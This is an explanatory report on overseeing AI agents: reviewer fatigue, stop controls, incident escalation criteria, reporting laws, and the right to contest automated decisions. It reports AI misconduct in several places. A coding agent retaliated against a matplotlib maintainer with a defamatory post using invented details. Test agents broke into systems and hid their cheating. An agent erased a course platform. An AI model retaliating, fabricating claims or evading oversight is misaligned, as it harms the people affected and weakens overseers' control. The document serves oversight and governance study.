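A supervisor's attention can matter as much as the agent's error rate. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong and the supervisor catches 60% of the errors. Then 4% of the work is wrong and goes unnoticed. If a better agent gets 5% wrong, but the supervisor relaxes and catches 10% of the errors, the figure rises to 4.5%. An agent that gets 1% wrong would still be an improvement even if nobody checked it. Greater reliability therefore usually makes up for weaker checking eventually, unless the operator responds by giving the agent access that lets a single error do much more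 damage.

### Responsibility without control

When OpenAI introduced an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control", since they could interrupt the agent or take over at any point. Passi and Singh object that such promises make users responsible without giving them the means to supervise. They call such users "moral crumple zones", a term from a 2019 article by Madeleine Clare Elish about humans and robots. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, these people absorb the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent, which protects whoever built the system or decided to use it.

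The retailer would create one if it made someone in accounts the agent's supervisor and asked her to approve 300 merges a day on top of her own work. She could not open the order histories or change the Friday target, but when a customer complained, the log would show that she had approved the merge.

Nobody took the blame for any of the laboratory incidents, so this part of Passi and Singh's case rests on argument and earlier research into automation. But the experiment with programmers does show how the problem could arise, because the less skilled participants fixed fewer defects without being correspondingly less confident. An agent can help people produce work they cannot check, and their employer may still hold them responsible for it.

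An operator can look for crumple zones, where a supervisor would be blamed for a failure she could not have prevented, before anything goes wrong. For each failure that she would have to answer for, the operator should ask what she would have seen, how long she would have had to react and what she could have done. If she would have seen nothing, had no time to react or been unable to do anything, the operator has to redesign her job or find another safeguard.

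### When a person is still the best check

Mitchell and colleagues share most of Passi and Singh's worries about human review, but they still consider it essential when an error would be serious or irreversible. Agents can combine their tools in too many ways for a developer to test every sequence beforehand, so somebody has to judge unusual actions as they come up.

Some questions also have no answer until a person decides what they want. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people had an agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The price of a day ticket changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, such as an average, the highest price or weekends only. A classifier cannot tell which calculation the user would prefer unless somebody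 specifies it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore expect human review to remain critical even as models improve.

People may also take more care when the stakes are high. One of the programmers said the experimental tasks felt unimportant, and that a serious task would have got more checking. That is plausible, so the experiment may understate what a good reviewer can do before an irreversible step. But high stakes don't guarantee care, since Grigorev let his agent run the command that erased his course platform.

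Reserving review for a few serious actions reduces approval fatigue, but it doesn't prevent complacency. If the retailer's agent proposes five permanent deletions a week and one in 200 is wrong, the reviewer will see a wrong one about every 40 weeks. A person is probably still the best final check on such actions, provided backups and access limits also protect against any mistake the reviewer misses.

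### The authority to stop an agent

In October 2026 Microsoft's Satya Nadella argued that companies should assume any advanced model they use could be compromised, and contain it from the start. He wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model at any time, even mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). The controls have to sit outside the model, so that stopping it does not depend on its cooperation.

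This argument holds despite Passi and Singh's criticism of pause buttons. The person who stops the agent need not be the one who notices the problem, since a monitor, a customer or a colleague can raise the alarm. Whoever stops it also need not understand the fault, as long as an unnecessary stop does little harm. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took hours to begin stopping the runs after an alert. A person with clear authority to stop the runs first might have helped as much as better observation.

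Under Nadella's other principles, every meaningful action should leave evidence that people can read and nobody can tamper with, and no model should be the only check on its own work. Together with the brake, these principles would provide some observation and control, but a company would still have to find people who know what good work looks like.

A stop control also needs some design work. Suppose the retailer's agent merges two accounts by deleting one and then copying its orders to the other. If somebody stops it between the two steps, the orders are lost. Copying first would leave only a duplicate if the agent were interrupted. Jobs the model has already started, such as sending a batch of emails, may also keep running after it stops, so whoever can stop the model should be able to cancel those jobs and withdraw the agent's credentials.

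### Slowing the work down on purpose

Companies often market agents as working smoothly without interruption. Passi and Singh argue that oversight needs deliberate friction, meaning points where the work slows down so that a person can inspect, challenge, redirect or stop it. They cite Amazon, which responded to major outages in its online shop with what its executives called "controlled friction", requiring more documentation, a second reviewer and extra approvals for risky changes to live systems.

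An approval button may delay a merge without making the employee think much about it. In the programming experiment, people who found a defect had usually tested for the particular thing that could go wrong. The retailer could replace "Approve merge" with a screen where the employee must enter whether the two customers have the same date of birth and which document confirms it, so that the employee has to look for evidence before the merge goes ahead. None of these studies tested that kind of question, so the retailer should first try it on cases where the right answer is already known.

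Checks also take time. If each one takes five minutes, checking 20 doubtful merges would take an hour and 40 minutes, while checking 1,000 routine ones would take more than 83 hours. It therefore makes sense to slow down only the actions that are hard to reverse or that the agent is likely to get wrong.

### Dividing the work

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that the Act does not specify the level at which that oversight must operate. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share the work that now falls mainly on individual users. The table combines their recommendations with what the experiments suggest.

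| | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provides access settings and explains what each one changes | Shows a few useful warning signs and provides a stop control outside the model | Lets people trace each part of the result to the steps behind it |
| Operating organisation | Appoints reviewers with enough time and the right expertise | Gives named people authority to stop the agent and revoke its credentials | Secures access to logs, arranges independent reviews and records failures |
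| Individual user | States the goal, the limits and any known exceptions | Answers questions about what the result is for | Checks the result against what they know and reports anything odd |

Developers should test their displays on people before relying on them, because a clearer display can make people more confident in wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked each requirement of a task to the relevant part of the agent's log, much as Passi and Singh recommend. Twelve people used it to judge an agent's answers. They found errors faster than with the ordinary display, but were only slightly more accurate, judging 37 of 48 cases correctly instead of 35. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The study was small, and participants could search the web themselves, which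 may have hidden some of the new display's benefit.

Organisations that operate agents have to pay for reviewers' time. Programmers who fixed a hidden defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task on average, and those who missed it spent 5.8. Part of the difference is time spent on the repair, but six minutes per review is probably too little. Agents also differ in how much review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

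Mitchell and colleagues add that organisations should rotate reviewers, train them to recognise their own fatigue, and maintain the skills that the agent would otherwise replace. The retailer could have its staff merge a few accounts by hand each week so they remember what a difficult case looks like.

Users should pass on what only they know before the run. A biologist knows why each fly counts separately, and a shop assistant may know that a father and son both buy furniture under the same name. Users should also say when a result looks wrong, but the organisation should not expect them to find a one-frame shift in a file they have never seen.

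## Testing the rules for passing an incident upwards

When a shop assistant says that a result looks wrong, somebody has to decide who else needs to know. A manager may be able to settle the matter, but the company that trained the model may also need to know, and in a serious case a regulator or another government may too. Passing an incident up this chain is called incident escalation. It depends on people applying rules, often in a hurry, unlike an agent's own report of a broken test.

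*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for passing an incident upwards and tests them on ten incidents. The rules cover the highest level of escalation, the decision to involve other countries. A furniture retailer will never make that decision, but most of the ways the rules failed could also occur inside a company.

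### The eight criteria

The team drew 27 candidate considerations from AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and banking, then reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes: escalation, an alert (which passes on information or offers help) or no action.

| | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | If not, discard it |
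| 2 | Is the system within the scope of the rules? | If not, discard it |
| 3 | Has an AI given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, are a dangerous model's stolen weights still at large, or does the developer lack confirmed control? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5 | Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
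| 6 | Does the harm cross borders, or does containing it need action abroad? | If so, escalate, or send an alert in milder cases |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | If so, send an alert, otherwise discard |

Intent is not on the list, because people can rarely establish it in the first hours and don't need it to decide. When the facts are uncertain, the assessor should assume the most lasting damage consistent with the first reports. For example, if the retailer does not yet know whether its backup covers the merged accounts, it should treat the order histories as lost until somebody has checked. It can lower the rating later, but if it starts too low, it may lose the chance to act.

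### Ten incidents on paper

The team picked incidents that covered different kinds of risk and classified each one using the criteria. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the classification would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | 5 |
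| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | 6 |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | 8 |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | 6 |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert | 8 |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed use of AI | Discard | 1 |
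| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about a user's violent chats before a school shooting | Discard | 1 |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate | 5 |
| A linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 5 |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which the AI system's part was clear, such as the espionage case. Elsewhere the results depended heavily on judgement. Gomez and colleagues write in one place that the Grok images reached the severity threshold when counted together, and in another that they reached only level 3 and were escalated because they had spread across borders. They also propose excluding no field of use, but they discarded the military case, which would probably have had the highest severity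 of the ten, under a military exclusion. An employee on call at night will find it even harder to classify cases consistently than researchers at a desk did.

The team tested its own framework on only ten incidents, and the second-to-last and last are not separate, since one is part of the other. All ten were prominent enough to become public, so the trial cannot show how well the criteria would work for hundreds of minor reports, or for an incident that nobody has recognised. The team acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently and recommends trying the criteria in exercises with several organisations.

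### From a blog post to an alert

The coding agent case is the closest to the misaligned behaviour that an operator might face. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. A volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing them of bias and "gatekeeping". Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on.

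The first public signal was the post itself. The first two questions are easy to answer, because an AI agent had acted on its own and no exclusion applied. On the third, Gomez and colleagues decided that the developer could still have intervened. But the question is whether the developer has confirmed control, and it is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed this without knowing who the developer was. A strict assessor might have escalated the case at this point.

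The team found no earlier incidents to group it with. The harm to one person's reputation scored 2 or 3 for severity, and it neither spread nor had permanent consequences abroad. Only question 8 remained, which covers serious harm that someone narrowly averted. The agent had published its post, so nothing had been averted. The team still chose an alert, because similar retaliation by many agents could do severe harm. An assessor who read the question literally would have discarded the case, so the same facts could support all three outcomes.

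The case could also be missed before anyone reached the first question. The framework starts once somebody has detected an incident, and the team expects most cases to come from developers or public databases. This developer may have received no signal, and the volunteer had no duty to report. Only the operator was likely to have a log connecting the post to a particular model and its instructions. If the operator didn't read that log, or kept quiet, the alert would depend on the volunteer complaining.

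### Definitions, data and triggers

Gomez and colleagues conclude that escalation depends on three layers. Definitions specify what counts as an incident, what kinds of harm matter and how to measure them. Data determine what the person applying the rules can observe. Triggers are the conditions that lead to a report. A trigger fails if nobody has defined its terms or if the person responsible cannot see the relevant facts.

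If the retailer tells staff to report any merge that "seriously harms" a customer, they have to agree on what serious harm is, and they might not learn of it until the customer complains. A rule to report any merge of two people with different dates of birth is narrower, but a simple database query can find every case.

Missing data can be in several places. Developers hold records of how people use their models, but none can tell whether the same fault is appearing in a competitor's products. In the Moltbook case, the platform's operator held the access logs. The Russian campaign mostly left no useful signal in any developer's systems, so better sharing between AI companies would not have revealed it. People connected its parts through intelligence work, journalism and media audits.

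The team warns against writing triggers before the other two layers exist. That is good advice for a treaty, but an operator can't wait for international agreement on what an incident is. In a shorter account of the research, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado accept that even imperfect working definitions would be a usable start.

### Rules that systematically miss incidents

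The study identifies four design patterns that cause whole classes of incident to go unreported. One is requiring confirmed harm before an incident must be reported. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but never learn what they did with the model. Yet California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, makes stolen weights reportable only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues also list property damage, but they cite the part of the law on employees who report. The definition that governs developers' reports, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not include property damage. The team would require immediate escalation for the three dangers in question 3, before anyone has confirmed an injury.

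Rules that assess each incident separately miss harm that accumulates. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 of the sexualised images an hour, but a single image might not have met the threshold. The team would group incidents that occur within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical component, 90 days if they share a behaviour, and 60 days if they share a setting. These windows may be too short, since investigators took months or years to link the parts of the Russian campaign. The team would also raise the severity rating when the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act does.

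Some triggers are legal phrases that nobody can test quickly. Under the AI Act, for example, a serious incident includes an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which an engineer cannot check on a dashboard. The team wants regulators and developers to agree on measurable substitutes in advance and test them on real cases.

The remaining pattern is a rule that looks for a distinct event when the harm is continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule triggered by the existence of such cases would never switch off. Banks have a similar problem with fraud, so they set a tolerated level and escalate when losses exceed it. If the rate among ChatGPT users rose to 0.1%, more than 200,000 additional people a week would show these signs, though no individual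 case would look unusual. Each developer now in effect chooses its own tolerated level, so the team wants common definitions and regular monitoring first.

### Three reporting duties

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
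| What triggers the duty | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for widespread rights infringements or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| When the clock starts | On discovery | On a determination, or on learning enough for a reasonable belief | On awareness |
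| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | High-risk rules postponed, in part to 2 December 2027 |

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services.

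SB 53 therefore probably did not require reports of the break-ins by test agents in 2026. The companies' accounts mention no deaths or injuries. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, so the deception trigger arguably applies, but someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk.

New York's clause, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, starts the reporting period even if the developer has not formally decided that an incident occurred, which gives developers less reason to delay that decision. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline also adds to the differences between states, which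 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes as in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law.

Article 73 covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that providers report these incidents to national market surveillance authorities. The deadlines in the table come from Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a guide for companies, which adds that providers must also report incidents their systems cause indirectly. For example, if an AI system gives a doctor a wrong analysis and the doctor's decision harms a patient, the provider has to report it.

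The EU duty was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the legal framework for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The new date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Since Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until then.

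Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty. Under Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

The retailer would have none of these duties for its wrongly merged accounts, although data-protection law might require a report. The developer may never hear of the merges unless the retailer tells it.

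### A deadline that starts too late

A shorter deadline speeds up only the last stage, reporting an incident once the company has noticed it. Suppose an incident goes unnoticed for 90 days, which is plausible because Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to find one of its break-ins. The report is then due by day 105 under a 15-day deadline and by day 93 under a 72-hour deadline. If the company notices within 30 days instead, the report is due by day 45 even under the 15-day deadline. Noticing the incident 60 days sooner saves five times as much time as cutting 12 days from the deadline.

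People who notice something odd may also fail to recognise it as a reportable incident. An engineer may see strange traffic, but a colleague has to connect it to an AI agent, and somebody else has to realise that the law may apply. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, only about half of incidents reach the person who files the report. OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incident response knew about it. Under New York's rule, a court might count an engineer's knowledge as the company's, in which case the 72 hours could run out before anyone senior had heard.

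Regulators are poorly placed to find incidents that a company has missed. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger rules, but its point is sound, because an outsider can't easily prove that a company should have reported an event it never recorded.

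### How much to report

Those who favour a high threshold worry that a regulator with too many minor cases may overlook a serious one, and that repeated false alarms make everyone slower to respond. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. Reporting also takes up the time of the engineers who should be fixing the problem.

A high threshold misses early warnings. At Moltbook, researchers reached about 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes, and the platform secured the database within hours of hearing from them. Little harm resulted, but the same weakness elsewhere might let criminals control people's agents. Aviation and the chemical industry have rules for learning from such near misses, but no binding AI law requires a company to report one on its own. A high threshold can also keep warnings from reaching the police, as in the case of the school shooting in Canada. OpenAI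 had closed the user's account over violent activity, but the case did not meet its internal threshold for telling the police.

Much of this dispute depends on the assumption that every report gets the same treatment. A system can accept many brief alerts and investigate only a few of them, which is why the framework's middle outcome is useful. California makes a similar distinction between reports of critical safety incidents. Its Office of Emergency Services must review those from developers but can choose whether to review those that members of the public submit.

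Staff should report some events without applying the severity test. Under international health rules, governments must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. A short list of such events adds few reports and spares staff a difficult judgement when they know least. For everything else, the right threshold depends on how many reports the recipients can read, which we can't learn from the ten test cases. An operator could start with a low threshold, count the reports for a month and then adjust it.

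### What operators need

The operator should name one person, and a deputy for nights and holidays, to decide whether to report an incident to the developer, a regulator or affected customers. At the retailer, that person should not be the manager who set the Friday target. Staff also need a list of events they must pass on at once, whatever the harm. The list might include an agent using a password that nobody gave it, altering a log or backup, or contacting an outsider without permission.

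Someone then has to preserve the evidence, because restoring a database can overwrite the traces of what went wrong, and many systems delete old logs automatically. After cutting off the agent's access, the retailer should copy the logs, the agent's instructions and the exact name of the model to a place the agent can't reach before starting repairs. It should send the first note without waiting to find out why the agent did it. California's reporting form is a good model for this note because it requires little more than the date, a short plain description and the reason the event qualifies.

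The operator also needs a contact at the developer before an incident occurs. When frontier developers release a model, SB 53 requires them to publish a way for people to communicate with them. A retailer that rents its agent through another company should ask that company who forwards reports and how soon to expect an answer. The retailer can't rely on the state to pass on warnings, since California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027.

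Legal protection for staff who speak up is limited. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticises this definition as too narrow. An engineer who looks after a package service and finds agents leaving notes there might not be protected. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

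Operators therefore have to provide the protection themselves. The retailer can promise in writing that nobody will suffer for an honest report, even a mistaken one, and give staff a way to report that bypasses their own manager. It should extend the promise to temporary workers and contractors, who may be watching the agent on a Thursday evening. To test whether people would use the system, the retailer can give them the facts of an old incident one at a time and note after which fact somebody calls the person in charge.

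## The right to challenge an automated decision

Staff can escalate an incident within their organisation, but the person harmed by an automated decision is usually outside it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as too low. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that her credit score was good.

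The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked for meaningful information about the logic of the check. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), she wanted to understand the basis of the calculation and correct it if necessary. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by telling her too little. That decision was final but left unclear what the company had to give her. A Vienna court that had to enforce it asked the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22).

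### What the company had to explain

The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her personal data it had used and how. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that telling people how far different data would have changed the result may help. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The intellectual property firm Inventa interprets the ruling as not requiring companies to disclose source code or exact formulas.

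Suppose a credit agency starts everyone at 500 points, adds 20 for each year at their current address and subtracts 60 for each unpaid bill. A phone company accepts anyone with at least 520. A woman with one year at her address and one unpaid bill scores 460. If the agency tells her that she would have passed without the bill, she knows to check it, and she may find that it belongs to her mother, who has the same name. She would also have passed with four years at her address, but she can't dispute the one year on record because it is correct.

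If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. It left the dispute between CK and Dun & Bradstreet for the Austrian court to decide.

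### From an explanation to a challenge

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, the person has explicitly consented or a law permits them. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

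These rights are of little use without an explanation of the decision. CK could have asked for a human reviewer, but she could only have told the reviewer that she disagreed. Inventa points out that the explanation must be concrete enough for people to check the data and contest the decision effectively.

The credit agency had to explain itself, even though it was the phone company that refused the contract, because of an earlier ruling. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it relies heavily on it. Otherwise a customer could be left without an explanation, because the phone company doesn't know how the score works and the agency hasn't refused her anything. The same could happen with an AI agent if the operator blames the model and the developer blames the operator's instructions.

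Article 22 has two important gaps. It covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it does not apply if an employee makes a real decision with a computer's help. Under guidelines from European data-protection authorities, a token review doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But outsiders can't easily tell an employee who considers each case from one who approves nearly everything out of fatigue. Article 22 also gives people a right to contest a decision without specifying when they should win.

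### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act adds duties for operators, which it calls deployers. Most of the duties relevant here apply to high-risk systems, including those listed in Annex III. The list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, for example, but not a furniture retailer's agent that tidies customer records.

| Provision | What it gives people | Position in early December 2026 |
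|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest certain fully automated decisions | In force |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that they are dealing with an AI system | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent human oversight, retained logs and notice that a high-risk system is involved in a decision | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
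| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but probably has little effect until 2 December 2027 |

Article 26 of the AI Act would help people challenge automated decisions in several ways. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, which reproduces the official text, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

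Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR's Article 22 does not. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) points out that Article 86 applies even when a human makes the final decision using an AI system's output. The decision must still have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But Article 86 provides only an explanation, so the person needs another law to get the decision changed. The law firm Steptoe notes that anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act may also complain to a market surveillance authority.

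The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, including Article 26. For high-risk systems in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the duty falls on providers, whatever the system's risk level, unless the use of AI is obvious from the situation.

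Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A customer could argue that Article 86 already covers her bank's system because it is on the list, while the bank could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet. The bank's argument seems somewhat stronger, but the amended text doesn't settle the matter.

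Some systems may remain exempt even after that. If a company puts a high-risk system into use before the rules apply and never significantly changes its design, the Act's duties for operators generally do not apply to that system, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. A private lender could keep an old credit-scoring system for years without having to explain its decisions under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply. AlgoSoc, a research programme on automated decisions, also warns that companies can argue that a listed system falls under an exception to the high-risk class, and that people affected by it would then lose the right to an explanation.

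### What a working challenge needs

Legal scholars and designers have studied what makes a decision open to challenge. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should give people an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules that govern whole systems. They base this right on due process, the principle that people should get notice and a fair hearing before an authority decides against them.

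Kaminski and Urban distinguish precise rules from open-ended standards, and rights to a procedure from rights to a particular outcome. Article 22 of the GDPR mostly gives people a procedure and leaves the details open. The retailer could go further and promise to answer a customer within five working days, and to separate the accounts unless it has evidence that they belong to the same person. The second promise would put the burden of proof on the retailer, which holds the records.

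In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues describe features and working practices that keep a system open to dispute throughout its life. These include explanations, requests for human review, built-in safeguards and tools that let outsiders examine the system. A complaints desk added after launch is not enough, because nobody can review a decision if the system never recorded how it was made. The framework also gives users control while the system is running, but outsiders usually don't know when it is running.

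To challenge a decision, a person first needs to know that an AI system made it. When the agent merges two accounts, the retailer could email both customers to say that an automated system has treated them as one person, and ask them to reply if this is wrong. Without that notice, the son who finds his father's sofa order in his account might assume that he had clicked on something by mistake.

The person then needs an identifiable operator to complain to. If several companies are involved, one of them should accept the complaint and deal with the others. The son should not have to find out which company trained the model.

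The operator needs to keep a record of what the system did and which data it used until people are likely to have noticed a mistake. Six months may be plenty for a refused phone contract, but many people go years between buying sofas, so the retailer should keep its record of merges for longer.

The complaint's reviewer must have the power to change the outcome. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often rely on an organisational chart to prove human oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer, specifying what that person may decide and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally. At the retailer, the reviewer should be able to separate merged accounts without asking the manager who wanted fewer duplicates.

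The last step is to remedy the mistake. Restoring a backup may recover the old account, but the retailer may also have to cancel a delivery, refund a payment or correct information it has sent to another company. It should then look for the same mistake in other accounts. If the agent wrongly merged 40 pairs of customers and four people complain, answering the complaints leaves 36 pairs uncorrected. A search for merged customers with different dates of birth could find most of the others.

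The order matters because a person who gets stuck at an early step cannot use the later ones. The retailer may have an excellent reviewer and a generous refund policy, but neither will help a customer who doesn't know where to complain.

### No need to prove misalignment

CK's right to an explanation depended on the decision and its effect on her, so she did not have to prove that Dun & Bradstreet's system was badly designed or that anyone had intended to treat her unfairly. The retailer's reviewer likewise only has to find out whether the father and son are different people, and can do this from their dates of birth without knowing whether the agent misread the records or merged them to hit its target.

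If customers had to prove misalignment, few complaints would succeed, because customers would need the agent's logs and the expertise to interpret them. Even then, the cause might remain uncertain. For example, Anthropic had the full transcripts of its models' break-ins in 2026 and still withdrew its first explanation.

An agent can also harm an outsider while doing what its operator wants. Suppose the retailer's manager tells it to merge every pair of customers with the same name and address. If the agent obeys, the son loses his order history even though the agent isn't misaligned. The right to challenge a decision therefore covers some harms that better alignment with the operator would not prevent.

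The operator should correct the customer's account without waiting to find the cause. It should still investigate afterwards, because the cause matters to the developer and a court may need it to decide who should pay.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The coding agent MJ Rathbun is a harder case because it made no formal decision about anyone. In February 2026, it attacked Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, in a blog post. Shambaugh had rejected its code because the project required a human who understood each change. The project had also reserved the task for beginners. Willison records that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to its post.

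In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the post used his personal information and presented invented details as facts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The incident happened outside a developer's test, unlike the break-ins of that summer.

The news site Ars Technica then made a second error by covering the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that AI had generated them. The table compares CK's case with Shambaugh's two attempts to get a correction.

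| What a challenge needs | CK's credit check | The agent's blog post | Ars Technica's quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that an AI acted | The phone company cited a credit check | Shambaugh recognised the account as an agent's | Shambaugh recognised the quotations as false, and the site admitted using AI |
| Identifiable operator | Dun & Bradstreet | Nobody for about six days, then an anonymous person | A known news site |
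| Record | Held by Dun & Bradstreet, which disclosed too little | Public activity, but no full logs | The article and Shambaugh's own post |
| Reviewer with power | A supervisory authority and the courts | Only the unknown operator had direct control of the agent | The site's editors |
| Remedy | A right to a proper explanation, after years of proceedings | An apology from the agent, but the post stayed online | Withdrawal of the article and an apology within days |

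Shambaugh sees Ars Technica's response as a sign that trust and reputation still worked, because readers knew whom to blame and the site had a reputation to protect. The agent had no such reputation, and people did not know who was responsible for it. Shambaugh publicly asked its operator to contact him, but at first nobody did.

The operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the operator described the project as a social experiment and claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication. The agent used models from several providers, so no single company had a complete view of what it was doing. It also ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh from the attack.

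The agent told its operator about comments on its work. The operator said they usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". Comments could therefore reach a human, but the operator usually left the agent to answer them. After the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it to be more professional. The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

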